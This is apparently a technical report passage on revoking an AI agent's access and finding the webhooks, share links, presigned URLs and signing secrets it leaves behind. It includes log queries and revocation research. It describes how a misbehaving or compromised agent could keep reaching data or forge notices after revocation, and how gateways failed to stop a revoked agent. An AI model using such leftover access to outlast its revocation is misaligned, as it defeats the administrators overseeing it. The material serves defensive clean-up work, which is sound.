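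The evidence is mixed on whether a Slack webhook keeps working after the agent's token is revoked. According to Slack's *auth.revoke method*, revoking a bot's token deactivates the bot user and removes it from its channels but leaves the app installed. The page doesn't mention webhooks. A 2022 reply to a question about this on a Salesforce forum says that revoking a token also revokes the webhooks associated with it.

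When an administrator deactivates a member's account, Slack revokes the member's API tokens but lists incoming webhooks among the features that remain active. Both could be true if the webhook depends on the app's token, not the member's. An administrator can check whether the webhook still works by posting a test message to it.

Deactivating an account can also end the webhook indirectly. Slack deactivates a company's internal app when all of its collaborators' accounts are inactive, which could easily happen if the agent was the only collaborator. University of Michigan's *Slack* reports that when a workspace administrator leaves, the apps they installed stop without warning to other members. If a workspace owner later reactivates an app, Slack issues new bot tokens but doesn't mention new webhook addresses, so an old copy of the URL might work again.

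Deleting the webhook is more reliable. Webhook Relay's *How to get Slack webhook URL* advises deleting the webhook from the app's settings or removing the app. Removing the app also revokes every token that belongs to the installation, according to Slack's *apps.uninstall method*.

Slack checks a webhook creator's rights in one case. If a workspace restricts who can post in its general channel, Slack rejects messages to that channel from a webhook whose creator isn't allowed to post there.

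### Outgoing subscriptions

The dashboard's webhook from the 09:30 example works in the opposite direction. Suppose the source data is in a repository on GitHub, a service that stores code and other files. The webhook then works as follows:

1. At 09:20 the agent's software asks GitHub to create a webhook, and supplies the dashboard's address, the events to report and a signing secret. GitHub checks the agent's token and its rights over the repository.
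2. GitHub stores these settings with the repository.
3. At 09:40 an employee uploads new figures. GitHub finds the stored settings and sends a description of the change to the dashboard.
4. The dashboard checks the signature and updates its display.

The agent needs its token only to set up the webhook. If the administrator revokes the token at 09:30, GitHub still sends the notice at 09:40. Someone using a share link has to present it to the service, but a webhook delivery involves no such request, so GitHub has no credential to reject. Blocking the agent's server at the company firewall doesn't stop the delivery either, because the data travels straight from GitHub to the dashboard.

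How much data a webhook sends depends on the service and the event. A GitHub notice about new files includes the names and email addresses of the people who made the changes, their descriptions of the changes, and the file paths, but not the files' contents. Stripe, a payments company, usually includes a copy of the record that changed, which can contain a customer's name, email address and billing address.

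The data goes to whoever controls the destination, and this can change. If the company that runs the dashboard lets its domain name lapse, the next person to register the name can receive the notices.

Roam, which makes virtual-office software, states unusually clearly in *Revoke access token* that revoking a token doesn't delete webhook subscriptions. Roam even sends those subscriptions a notice of the revocation, including the ones that belong to the app that lost its token. An agent's operator could therefore learn of the revocation through a webhook that is still active.

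GitHub does something similar with GitHub Apps, programs that an organisation installs and gives access to chosen repositories. When a user revokes an app's authorisation, the app can no longer act for that user, and GitHub (2018) introduced a webhook event that notifies the app. The app remains installed, according to GitHub's text in DagsHub's *authorization_event.md*. It can therefore keep receiving notices about the organisation's repositories.

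Each GitHub App has exactly one webhook, which covers every repository and organisation that has given the app access. According to GitHub's *Disabling webhooks*, nobody can delete it, and only the app's owner or a manager the owner has chosen can deactivate it. If an outside company owns the agent's app, the administrator can uninstall the app instead. This should end deliveries, since the webhook covers only repositories and organisations that the app can access, according to GitHub's *Types of webhooks*.

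An ordinary repository webhook is easier to end, because an administrator can deactivate or delete it in the repository's settings. Deleting a webhook that the agent created is safer than deactivating it, since somebody can turn a deactivated one back on.

Organisation webhooks, which cover all of an organisation's repositories, can be much harder to deal with. *Create an organization webhook*, a copy of GitHub's programming reference, states that users can't list, view or edit webhooks that an OAuth app created. Other OAuth apps can't see them either. If the reporting agent worked through an OAuth app, its token may be the only credential that can list the webhook, and the administrator has just revoked it. It is better to list and delete the app's webhooks with that token before revoking it, provided the agent isn't doing damage in the meantime.

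### What each kind of revocation ends

"Probably" in this table marks an answer inferred from where the service stores the webhook. If the webhook is attached to a channel, repository or company account, there is no obvious reason for the service to remove it when one person or program leaves.

| Webhook | Revoke the creator's token | Remove the app | Delete the creator's account |
|---|---|---|---|
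| Slack incoming webhook | Unclear | Stops | Keeps working, unless Slack also deactivates the app |
| Discord incoming webhook | Probably keeps working | Probably keeps working | Probably keeps working |
| Power Automate HTTP trigger | Probably still starts the flow | Not applicable | May still start the flow, but steps that use the deleted account should fail |
| GitHub repository or organisation webhook | Probably keeps delivering | Probably keeps delivering | Probably keeps delivering |
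| GitHub App webhook | Keeps delivering if the app stays installed | Stops for that organisation | Probably keeps delivering if an organisation owns the app |
| Stripe endpoint | Probably keeps delivering | Not applicable if the agent used the company's own API key | Probably keeps delivering |

An administrator can test an incoming webhook by posting a harmless message to it. For an outgoing subscription, the sender's delivery log is more useful than the receiver's, because the company may not control the receiver. GitHub and Stripe keep a delivery log for each webhook.

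### How the signing secret works

Anyone on the internet can send a request to the dashboard's address, so the dashboard needs a way to recognise genuine notices. The usual method is an HMAC computed with a secret that the sender and the dashboard share.

Suppose the agent also registered the dashboard with Stripe, to report refunds. At 09:25:00 UTC on 30 November, Stripe sends this message, shortened here:

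```
Stripe-Signature: t=1796030700,v1=<64 hexadecimal digits>

{"type":"charge.refunded","amount":4200}
```

The number after t is the sending time, in seconds since the start of 1970. The dashboard's software checks the message in four steps:

1. It joins the time, a full stop and the body exactly as they arrived:

```
1796030700.{"type":"charge.refunded","amount":4200}
```

2. It computes HMAC-SHA256 over this text with its copy of the secret.
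3. It compares the result with the value after v1, and rejects the message if they differ.
4. It subtracts the sending time from its own clock. The message arrived at 1796030702, so it is 2 seconds old. Stripe's programming libraries accept up to 300 seconds by default.

The last step limits replay, in which somebody copies a genuine message and sends it again. If a thief resends this one at 09:40, it is 900 seconds old and the dashboard refuses it. The thief can't change the timestamp to a newer one, because the signature covers the timestamp as well as the body. When Stripe retries a failed delivery, it signs the message again with a new timestamp, so its retries still pass.

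A replay within the first five minutes would also pass. A2A Project's *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A*, a guide for developers of communicating agents, therefore recommends that receivers also record each message's unique ID and reject duplicates.

GitHub signs only the body. It publishes a test case that developers can use to check their software:

```
secret:     It's a Secret to Everybody
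body:       Hello, World!
signature:  sha256=757107ea0eb2509fc211221cce984b8a37570b6d7586c22c46f4379c8b043e17
```

GitHub's signature doesn't cover a time, so a copied message passes the signature check until somebody changes the secret. GitHub gives each delivery an identifier, but puts it in a header the signature doesn't cover, so an attacker could replace it. The secret is also optional, according to the documentation for Octokit, a set of programming libraries for GitHub. A receiver with no secret has to identify genuine messages some other way.

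Anyone with the signing secret can forge messages to the receiver, but can't use the secret to read from GitHub or Stripe. A false refund on a dashboard is a nuisance, but a forged payment notice could cause a shop to ship goods nobody has paid for.

The agent often has a copy of this secret, because it chose the secret or received it when it created the subscription. Revoking the agent's token doesn't change the secret. Deleting the subscription doesn't stop the receiver from accepting forged messages, because the receiver checks them with its own copy. The administrator also has to remove the secret from the receiver.

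### Changing the secret

If the company still needs the dashboard, the administrator can keep the subscription and rotate its secret. The sender and receiver rarely switch at the same moment, so some services keep both secrets valid for a period.

Stripe lets the administrator expire the old secret at once or keep it for up to 24 hours. During the overlap, Stripe signs each message once with each secret, and the receiver needs only one signature to match. Suppose the administrator rotates the secret at 09:30 with a 24-hour overlap and replaces the secret in the dashboard at 09:35. From then on, the dashboard can verify every genuine message with the new secret alone, and the agent's copy of the old one is useless.

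If the dashboard keeps accepting the old secret "until the overlap ends", the agent can forge messages for another day. The overlap exists to prevent lost messages, and the receiver can stop accepting the old secret before it ends. Expiring the old secret at Stripe doesn't protect a receiver that still accepts it.

A GitHub webhook has only one secret at a time, so the receiver has to accept both the old and new secrets during the change. The administrator then changes the secret at GitHub, and afterward the receiver stops accepting the old one. Skipping this overlap disables the old secret sooner but can lose notices, because GitHub doesn't automatically resend failed deliveries. If a misbehaving agent has the old secret, it seems reasonable to risk losing a few notices, since somebody can resend them by hand.

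Public-key signatures avoid most of this work. A2A Project describes a sender that signs each message with a private key and publishes the matching public keys at a known address. Each message includes an ID for its key, which the receiver uses to fetch the right public key. The sender can change keys without contacting every receiver, and an agent that only set up the subscription never has a key it could use to forge messages.

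### Subscriptions that expire

Some services make outgoing subscriptions temporary. On Google Drive, a program gets notices about changes by creating a notification channel, which lasts one hour by default. The program can request up to one day if it is watching a single file, or one week if it is watching all the changes visible to an account. Google doesn't renew channels automatically, so the program has to create a new one before the old one expires.

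If the reporting agent created a one-week channel at 09:20 on 30 November, notices could continue until 09:20 on 7 December. It's unclear whether revoking the agent's token ends them sooner, but once the agent has lost access, it can't create a replacement channel. The notices also reveal less than Stripe's. They show what kind of change occurred, but the receiver needs its own access to read the file.

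Ending a channel early can be difficult. If an ordinary user account created it, Google accepts a stop request only from the same user through the same application, and the request must include the channel's identifiers. An administrator who has already revoked the application's access, or who doesn't have the identifiers, may have to wait for the channel to expire. A forgotten GitHub webhook is worse because it can keep sending data for years.

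### When one agent gives another a callback address

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents built by different companies give each other tasks. Suppose that at 09:10 the reporting agent asks a forecasting agent at another company for a sales forecast that will take several hours. Instead of keeping a connection open, it provides push notification settings, which tell the forecasting agent where to send updates:

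```
{
  "url": "https://hooks.example.com/forecast",
  "token": "<random string for this task>",
  "authentication": {
    "scheme": "Bearer",
    "credentials": "<secret>"
  }
}
```

These settings combine an outgoing subscription with a secret. The forecasting agent includes the secret in each update, and the receiver checks it. Anyone who copies the settings from the forecasting agent's database could send the receiver false updates. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, advises using a different token for each set of settings, so that a leak affects only one task.

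The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the webhook settings to last until the task is complete or somebody explicitly deletes them. They have no expiry field, and the rule doesn't tie them to the credentials of the agent that supplied them. If the administrator revokes the reporting agent's access at 09:30, the forecasting agent can therefore keep sending updates until it finishes the forecast. Ghumare suggests that developers test for this independence by stopping the client mid-task and checking that updates still arrive.

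A task may also never finish. The forecasting agent can pause the task to ask for more information or authorisation, and the specification treats a paused task as interrupted, not ended. If the forecasting agent asks a question at 09:35, the reporting agent can no longer answer it, and the settings could last indefinitely. Few updates would go out while the task waits, but they could resume if another user with access continued the task.

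The updates can contain more than they once did. A2A Project's guide, written for an earlier version of the protocol, let the sender report only a task's identifier and new status. In version 1.0, an update contains a task, a message, a status change or a piece of output, so the forecast itself may go to the callback address. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* still listed 1.0 as the connector's supported version in November 2026.

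To stop the updates, an authorised client sends this request to the forecasting agent:

```
DELETE /tasks/{task ID}/pushNotificationConfigs/{settings ID}
```

Once a client deletes the webhook settings, the specification forbids further notices to that address. But the forecasting agent must first check that the client is allowed to delete them, so the reporting agent can't do so after it loses access. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, for example, requires an OAuth permission for deletion. The administrator should delete the settings before revoking the reporting agent's access. Otherwise, the administrator will have to use another account with access to the same tasks or ask the forecasting agent's operator. The protocol lists settings one task at a time, so a clean-up script has to go through every task.

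Cancelling the task is less dependable because the specification only requires the remote agent to attempt cancellation. Zhu and Wang warn that work the agent has already passed to other systems may continue afterwards.

A restart can also delete the settings by accident. Ghumare points out that the protocol's Python library can keep them in memory, where they are lost, or in a database, where they survive. The administrator usually can't tell which one another company uses.

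If the company controls the callback address, it can make the receiver reject the old token, and the forecasting agent may stop trying after repeated failures. The company can't do this if the reporting agent supplied an outside address. The specification recommends that remote agents refuse addresses on private networks, but this protects the remote agent's own network, and a stranger's public address can still pass the check.

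## Should revoking an agent cancel everything it issued?

Most of the services described so far leave some of an agent's links working after an administrator revokes the agent's access. Whether that is a fault depends on why the administrator revoked it. Cascading revocation also cancels whatever the revoked party had granted to others. That is appropriate when an attacker has taken over the agent, but not necessarily when the agent has finished its job, because clients and colleagues may still need its links.

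### How databases handled it

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes cascading revocation in System R, a database IBM was developing. A user who created a table could let others read or change it, and could also let them pass those rights on. If the user later revoked a grant, System R reset everyone's rights to what they would have been if the grant had never been made. Anyone who had received access through that grant therefore lost it too, unless they also had it from an independent source.

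Two users could try to keep a revoked right by granting it to each other, so that each seemed to have a source for it. Griffiths and Wade prevented this with timestamps. A grant survives only if the person who made it still has the right from an earlier grant. Suppose Bob gives Dan the right to delete rows at time 20, Dan passes it to Eve at time 25, and Carol also gives it to Dan at time 30. If Bob revokes his grant at time 35, Dan keeps the right because of Carol's grant. Eve loses it because Dan passed it to her before Carol gave it to him.

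S3 is more lenient than System R about permissions, because a link can rely on a permission the agent received after signing it. It is stricter about keys, because deactivating the key that signed a link disables the link even if the agent has another key with the same permissions. The key rule resembles System R's optional labelled grants, which tie everything passed on under a label to one source. Griffiths and Wade added labels to imitate capability systems, in which each grant is a copy of one particular right.

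Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, objected that cascades can be very disruptive. If an employee gets promoted and loses some old permissions, a cascade also removes everything the employee had granted to colleagues, and somebody has to grant it all again. They proposed a non-cascading revocation, in which the employee loses the permission but the database reissues the dependent grants in the revoker's name.

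The revoker can then become responsible for grants they never made, so Bertino and colleagues suggest notifying the revoker or logging who originally made each grant. Transferring an agent's Google Drive files creates much the same problem, because the new owner may not know about the open links that come with them.

### Eight kinds of revocation

Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified the possibilities along three dimensions, which Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, call propagation, dominance and resilience. Suppose an administrator lets both the reporting agent and the sales manager share a spreadsheet. The sales manager also gives the agent access, so the agent has it from two people, and the agent then gives access to the auditor. When the administrator revokes the agent's access, there are three things to settle:

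- Propagation: a local revocation affects only the agent, while a global one also removes the auditor's access.
- Dominance: a weak revocation leaves the access that the sales manager gave the agent. A strong one removes that too, because the sales manager's own right to share came from the administrator.
- Resilience: a delete removes the permission, but the sales manager could grant it again tomorrow. A negative revocation adds a denial that overrides any new permission until somebody lifts it.

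The three dimensions have two options each, which gives eight kinds of revocation. Cramer and Casini argue that a weak negative revocation is contradictory, because it would have to both override other people's grants and leave them alone.

The links in the earlier sections fit into this scheme fairly well:

| Action against the agent | Propagation to its links | Dominance | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
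| S3: remove the role's permission | Global | Weak, because a bucket policy can still allow access | Delete |
| S3: explicitly deny the role access | Global | Strong, because a deny overrides any allow | Negative |
| Azure: remove the identity's roles, when the link is a user delegation SAS | Global | Weak, because a role over the whole subscription still counts | Delete |
| Azure: remove the identity's roles, when the account key signed the link | Local | Weak | Delete |
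| Share link: revoke the agent's OAuth token | Probably local | Weak | Delete, because a user can approve the agent again |

A database could offer the revoker a choice of all eight. With links, the service's design usually fixes how revocation propagates, and the administrator can only choose among the actions the service provides. Some actions also have mixed results. For example, deleting an agent's Google account without transferring its files is a global revocation for files the agent owned and a local one for files that belong to other people.

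The scheme assumes that the system records who has access and who granted it. Nobody knows who holds a bearer link, and rotating an Azure account key cancels every link the key signed, whichever agent or employee issued it.

Cramer and Casini also found that the order of events can matter too much under Hagström's definitions. Suppose the administrator gave both the agent and the auditor access directly. If the agent shares the file with the auditor just before a strong global delete, the auditor loses even the access the administrator gave, but the auditor is unaffected if the agent tries to share it just after the delete. An agent that shares files every few minutes could easily cause this loss by accident.

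Standing denials can also make access slow to check. In *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues studied denials whose precedence depends on who comes earlier in the delegation chain. They proved that, with a safe definition of such denials, deciding whether somebody has access is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Limiting the length of delegation chains makes the problem manageable.

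### Why the reason matters

Cramer and Casini contrast an employee who moves to another position with a user who has abused their rights. The employee's earlier grants were probably sensible, so it makes sense to keep them, while the abusive user's grants are suspect. Agents need the same distinction, but the case for cascading revocation is stronger for bearer links than for grants in a database.

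Revoking a compromised agent should cancel every link it issued, including those from before the compromise. Suppose an attacker took control of the reporting agent at 09:10. The agent's transcript contains complete copies of earlier links, which the attacker can use without being the intended recipient. A database grant to the auditor would be useless to the attacker, who would still have to sign in as the auditor.

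Another reason, according to South, is that agents can pass authority to sub-agents, so one compromised identity can affect many others, and an incomplete removal can leave a persistent backdoor. The remedy South describes includes removing the agent's identifier from every access control list. That step would miss an open Google Drive link, because the "anyone" permission doesn't contain the agent's identifier.

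If the company is only retiring the agent, canceling everything it issued does needless damage. The client was told to expect a week to download the report, the supplier may be halfway through an upload, and the dashboard still has to receive notices. But keeping everything leaves links that nobody is responsible for, some of which never expire. South's off-boarding process has the company transfer or decommission whatever the agent owns, and the same approach seems sensible for links. A named employee should take over each link that people still need, and the administrator should cancel the rest.

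An administrator may also want to suspend an agent while investigating it. Bertino and colleagues proposed negative authorisations partly for this purpose. A negative authorisation blocks a user's permissions without deleting them, so lifting it restores them. It doesn't affect people to whom the suspended user had already granted access. A deny on an S3 role, however, also disables the agent's existing links, which is safer when the administrator suspects misuse but doesn't yet know what happened.

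If nobody knows why an agent behaved oddly, cancelling its links is generally the better default, because a client whose link fails will usually complain and can then get a new one, while a stranger using a working link won't report it. Webhooks need more care, because cancelling one can lose notices that the sender won't resend.

### When authority has another source

Agents also share helpers. Suppose the reporting agent and a billing agent both use a charting agent, which uses a storage agent. If an administrator withdraws only the reporting agent's permission to use the charting agent, a simple cascade would disable both helpers and interrupt billing.

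Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking a single delegation instead. They represent agents as points in a graph and delegations as arrows, or edges. Authority starts at one or more trusted roots, and an agent has it if at least one unbroken path leads there from a root. If G is the whole graph and e is the withdrawn edge, the agents that lose authority are:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

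Here reach(G) means all the agents a root can reach, and the backslash means "without". In the example, the charting agent is still reachable through billing, so T is empty and both helpers keep working. This is close to Griffiths and Wade's rule about independent sources. VERA adds signed records so an outside company can check the result without contacting a central service.

Simple cascades can also revoke too little. If the storage agent belongs to another company, a cascade that covers only the first company's records would miss it, even when its only authority came through the withdrawn delegation. Software can also miss an agent by handling revocations one at a time. Withdrawing only the reporting delegation or only the billing delegation disables no agents. If an administrator withdraws both, the charting agent has no source of authority left, but software that checks each withdrawal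 separately and combines the results still leaves it active. The software has to remove both edges before working out which agents are still reachable.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several sources of authority. The VERA method preserved a shared agent's authority in all 320 cases where the agent still had another source, while a simple cascade revoked it. The method worked on these workflows, but the tests don't measure how often companies will face the problem.

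VERA treats multiple sources of authority as alternatives, so it doesn't cover an action that needs two people's approval. It is also unsuitable for a compromised agent, because another valid source of authority doesn't make that agent trustworthy. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking everything an agent holds is appropriate if somebody has stolen its key.

### How to tell when nothing is left

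Working out who should lose authority doesn't prove that they have lost it. Zhu and Wang define a state they call root-scoped quiescence, in which nothing can take further effect under the revoked authority. The root is the original grant, such as the company's permission for the agent to prepare reports. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

1. A central ledger retires the grant, after which nobody can issue anything new under it.
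2. Each service installs a fence, which is a check that refuses any later action under the retired grant.
3. Each service accounts for the tasks, credentials, webhooks and other items that depended on the grant, and for any action it accepted before the fence.
4. The services match up everything they passed to one another. Otherwise, two services could both appear idle while a message was travelling between them.
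5. An independent verifier checks the evidence and returns a verdict.

The verdict is "quiescent" if the evidence is complete and nothing is still active. It is "not quiescent" if the evidence shows something still active, and "indeterminate" if a service can't provide the evidence. Waiting alone never changes "indeterminate" to "quiescent".

When an agent is retired, work that other people need can continue without the agent's old grant if it has another sufficient source of authority and the service switches it to that source in one recorded step. An S3 presigned URL can't be switched because its signature depends on one key, so a remaining employee or agent would have to issue a new link.

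Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases, and all 17 gave the outcome they had registered. In the two cases where the test program only sent a cancellation, an action already under way still took effect. Retiring the grant without a fence also let the action through, but adding the fence blocked it. Two cases with missing evidence correctly came out as indeterminate. A separate checker agreed on all 17 and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

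The tests used a local ledger and harmless stand-ins for real actions, with no live providers. They show that the software follows its own rules, but they don't show whether AWS, Google or Slack could supply the evidence those rules require. Many services probably can't supply it. S3, for example, has no list of the presigned URLs an agent has signed.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, did test real network delivery. They studied gateways, servers that stand between agents and their tools and keep a local copy of each agent's permissions. Their "outcome contract" divides a revocation into six stages:

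| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a notice |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the agent |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a stated period |

A revocation is complete only if C0 holds and C4 and C5 hold at every gateway. C0 to C3 aren't enough, because two runs can be identical through C3 and then differ. In one, every gateway blocks the agent, while in the other a gateway never gets the message and lets an action through.

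In the main experiment, two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways, and the researchers cut one receiver off from its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gateways allowed every call assigned to them, which was 112 of the 225 test calls in each of 30 rounds. A second deployment gave the same result. The 112 reflects how the test calls were assigned, so it doesn't estimate how often real revocations fail.

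Another test used an agent that could choose its next step after each result. With the fault, it made 344 calls after the revocation, which produced 145 effects on files and databases. Without the fault, the gateways refused all 31 calls it made after the revocation.

### A signed URL that nobody recorded

Suppose the reporting agent signed the client's download link on its own machine and nobody recorded it. Without further evidence, none of these methods can be used to confirm that the link has stopped working.

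VERA works out which agents lose authority in the graph it has. Its proof requires a signed list of every agent the authority can reach, and signed records of the delegations to the agents that lose it. A client with a link is neither on the list nor the recipient of a recorded delegation, so the result can be exactly right for the graph and still omit the link.

The outcome contract covers a declared set of gateways and calls over a stated period. The client downloads the report from S3 without going through a gateway. The monitor could therefore correctly show the revocation as complete while the client, or anyone else with the link, can still download the file.

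Zhu and Wang's proof assumes that nobody can pass on authority without going through the central issuer, and that every item records the authority it depends on. It also assumes a complete list of the services and routes through which someone could use the authority. Signing a URL offline bypasses the issuer and leaves no record, so the first two assumptions fail.

If that list includes S3 and correctly states that S3 can't provide the required evidence, the verdict is "indeterminate", which is uninformative but accurate. It is worse if the list omits a service, such as an Azure storage account whose key the agent had copied. The verifier can't detect the omission and could return "quiescent" while an account-key SAS still works. The theorem would still hold, because it assumes a complete list. Zhu and Wang leave such omissions to audits.

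They also prove that better software can't remove the uncertainty. If a service offers neither a complete inventory nor an enforceable fence, a situation with a live link can look identical from outside to one without. No method that relies on the remaining evidence can then always give a definite, correct answer.

The missing record is less serious on S3, though, because denying the agent's role access to the file blocks new downloads even through links that nobody knows about. This fence isn't enough by itself for Zhu and Wang's certificate, which also requires an account of what S3 accepted before the deny took effect. For an account-key SAS, the equivalent is rotating the key.

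Links that still work after an agent is revoked can also be left to expire, if somebody can prove when they will. Any S3 link signed in a role session expires no later than the session does. If the agent had a permanent key, waiting seven days after its last run doesn't prove that its links have expired, because it could have signed them with a future start date.

### Chains of offline tokens

The problem is harder when recipients can create further tokens themselves. Some token formats, including Macaroons and Biscuits, let a holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. The reporting agent could restrict a token for all sales files to a single region and give it to a sub-agent, which could narrow it again for another sub-agent. This helps limit access, but the issuer may have no record of the later tokens.

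South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved", because there is no clear way to tell everyone along the chain at once that the first agent has lost its access. The 2026 research doesn't really change this. VERA leaves the delivery of revocations out of scope, and Zhu and Wang's protocol needs records that an offline chain doesn't create.

South suggests broadcasting revocations through the Shared Signals Framework, a standard that services use to exchange security notices. This should help, but Liu, Yu and Zhang used that framework in their main experiment, and half the gateways kept accepting the agent after a receiver had stored the revocation notice. A service also has to know that a notice about the first agent applies to a token several steps down the chain.

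South also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, to reduce the damage if revocation comes late. The service then has to count each use, including uses of any narrower copies, or an agent could multiply its allowance by making more tokens. An ordinary S3 presigned URL has no such counter.

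## How are the surviving links and secrets found and cancelled?

An administrator can list most of the share links and webhooks an agent has created, but no service can list the URLs that the agent's software signed on its own machine. Responders therefore revoke the agent's keys before searching for individual links, because revoking a key also invalidates signed URLs that nobody knows about.

### The order of work

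1. Stop the agent from issuing anything new. The administrator stops its process and scheduled runs, and removes its right to sign in or assume a role. A running agent could otherwise create another link just after the administrator finishes listing them.
2. End the credential or key that signed its links. One action can cancel hundreds of links, including unrecorded ones.
3. List the recorded capabilities, such as share links, invites and webhooks. The administrator should save each entry, since deleting it may remove the only note of what it allowed.
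4. Cancel them one by one. If people still need a link, a named employee can take it over or replace it.
5. Test from outside the company with a copy of each link.
6. Search the logs for use before the cut-off. This can take days, and a link that still works can do more damage in the meantime.

Logging is an exception to this order. If the relevant logs are off, the administrator should turn them on at the start, because they won't include requests made before then. After the cut-off, they may still record failed attempts to use a link, which show that somebody has a copy of it.

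Sometimes the clean-up needs the agent's own access, as with GitHub organisation webhooks and Telegram invites. In these cases the administrator can stop the agent's process, use its credentials to list and delete what it created, and then revoke the credentials. If an attacker may have the credentials, it is better to revoke them immediately, even though this makes the clean-up harder.

### What each provider records

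| Event | Log entry | Must somebody turn the log on first? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing an S3 presigned URL | None | – |
| Using an S3 presigned URL | CloudTrail data event or S3 server access log | Yes |
| Requesting an Azure user delegation key | GetUserDelegationKey | Yes |
| Signing an Azure SAS | None | – |
| Using an Azure SAS | Storage log entry with a hash of the signature | Yes |
| Signing a Google URL with a downloaded key | None | – |
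| Signing a Google URL through signBlob | SignBlob | Yes |
| Opening a Google Drive file to anyone with the link | change_document_visibility | Usually not |
| Creating an anonymous SharePoint or OneDrive link | AnonymousLinkCreated | Usually not |
| Creating a GitHub repository webhook | hook.create, in the organisation's audit log | Usually not |
| Creating a Discord webhook or invite | WEBHOOK_CREATE or INVITE_CREATE, in the server's audit log | Usually not |

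Services generally record the creation of a share link or webhook because they have to store it anyway, but generating a signature offline involves no request to the service, so it has no record of the signature's creation.

### Finding S3 presigned URLs in the logs

When de Jager signed test links, neither of AWS's two logs of S3 activity recorded the signing. These logs are CloudTrail data events, which record operations on individual files, and server access logs, which record requests to a bucket. Both can record the use of a link, but they are off by default, partly because they cost money.

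| Question | Field in the server access log | Field in the CloudTrail data event |
|---|---|---|
| Was the signature in the address? | authtype is QueryString | AuthenticationMethod is QueryString |
| Was it a presigned URL? | request_uri contains X-Amz-Expires | requestParameters contains X-Amz-Expires |
| Who signed it? | requester | userIdentity |
| Where did the request come from? | remoteip | sourceIPAddress |

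An administrator can search stored access logs with Athena, AWS's tool for running database queries on files. This query adapts one from AWS to find links signed by the reporting agent's role:

```
SELECT requestdatetime, remoteip, key, httpstatus, request_uri
FROM s3_access_logs
WHERE authtype = 'QueryString'
  AND request_uri LIKE '%X-Amz-Expires=%'
  AND requester LIKE '%report-agent%';
```

A log entry can reveal a link that nobody knew about and how long it has left. De Jager published a CloudTrail entry for a download at 16:48:09. Its X-Amz-Date was 16:14:48 and its X-Amz-Expires was 3600 seconds, so the link could work until 17:14:48 at the latest. The entry also includes the ID of the access key that signed the link, which is the key to deactivate.

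Some results will be harmless, such as downloads from the S3 web console, which normally have a 300-second expiry, and copies that S3 makes between regions. The query misses uploads through a presigned web form, which appear in the logs with the authentication type HtmlForm. An administrator should search for those separately.

When somebody opens a presigned URL, the browser may also request the site's icon, favicon.ico, which the link doesn't cover. S3 refuses that request and logs a misleading "AccessDenied", even though the download succeeded. The query above excludes these icon requests because they have no signature.

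AWS removes the signature from the requested address before writing it to either log, so an administrator normally can't copy a working link from there. However, de Jager's access log from 2023 has a complete signature in the Referer field, because the browser sent the presigned URL as the Referer when it requested an icon. For a link signed with a permanent key, that field could contain everything needed to use the link. A link signed in a role session also needs its session token, which is hidden in de Jager's published sample. It is therefore sensible to restrict access to these logs.

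If the search finds suspicious use but nobody can identify the credential, s3:signatureAge can block all older presigned requests to a bucket as an emergency measure.

### Finding Azure and Google links

Azure's storage logs are also off by default. *Cloud forensics* (Azed, Dreymann and P, 2025) describes the logged request for a user delegation key as the record of a user delegation SAS being created. That is slightly misleading. A GetUserDelegationKey entry at 09:05 could represent one link to the auditor or a thousand links to strangers, because one key can sign many links.

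The sample query for these requests shows the requester's sign-in name. An agent's identity often has no sign-in name, and Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* recommends the RequesterObjectId field instead.

Signing an account-key SAS leaves no log entry. If the agent fetched the account key from Azure, the Azure activity log should contain an entry for that, but if the agent received the key in its settings, there may be no entry. An administrator who knows the agent had the key should rotate it without waiting for evidence of a link.

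Once somebody uses a SAS, the storage log shows a SHA-256 hash of its signature, not the signature itself. SHA-256 is an ordinary hash function, so an administrator with a copy of the link can compute the same value and search for it:

1. Copy the value after sig= in the link.
2. Decode its web encoding, for example by changing %2B back to a plus sign.
3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the result.
4. Search the AuthenticationHash field for that hash:

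```
StorageBlobLogs
| where AuthenticationHash has "<hash of the signature>"
| project TimeGenerated, OperationName, Uri, CallerIpAddress, StatusText
```

The hash stays the same whoever uses the link, so searching for it finds every recorded use, even from different IP addresses, but doesn't identify the holders. If the administrator has no copy of the link, they can look for requests whose authentication type is SAS or DelegationSas and group them by hash. According to Elastic's *Azure Storage Blob Retrieval via AzCopy*, the logged URL still includes each link's expiry time and permissions.

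SAS use doesn't appear in Microsoft Entra's sign-in logs, so a clean sign-in history doesn't rule it out. Investigators can also be misled when somebody uses an account key in Azure Storage Explorer, Microsoft's desktop tool, because the log shows the key for the first operations but a SAS for later downloads. Azed and colleagues recommend reading the whole sequence before deciding which credential the person used.

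Google records signBlob calls as Data Access logs. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, these are off by default for every service except BigQuery, its data-analysis service. An administrator can't turn them on for signBlob alone, and has to turn them on for Google's whole IAM interface or for all services (Google Cloud's *Service Account Credentials audit logging* explains this). This filter then finds the calls:

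```
protoPayload.serviceName="iamcredentials.googleapis.com"
protoPayload.methodName="SignBlob"
```

A signBlob log entry shows that somebody requested a signature, but it doesn't prove that the result was a link, because signBlob can sign any text. Signing with a downloaded service account key leaves no such entry. Google always records the creation of HMAC keys, which helps to find a signing key that the agent made for itself.

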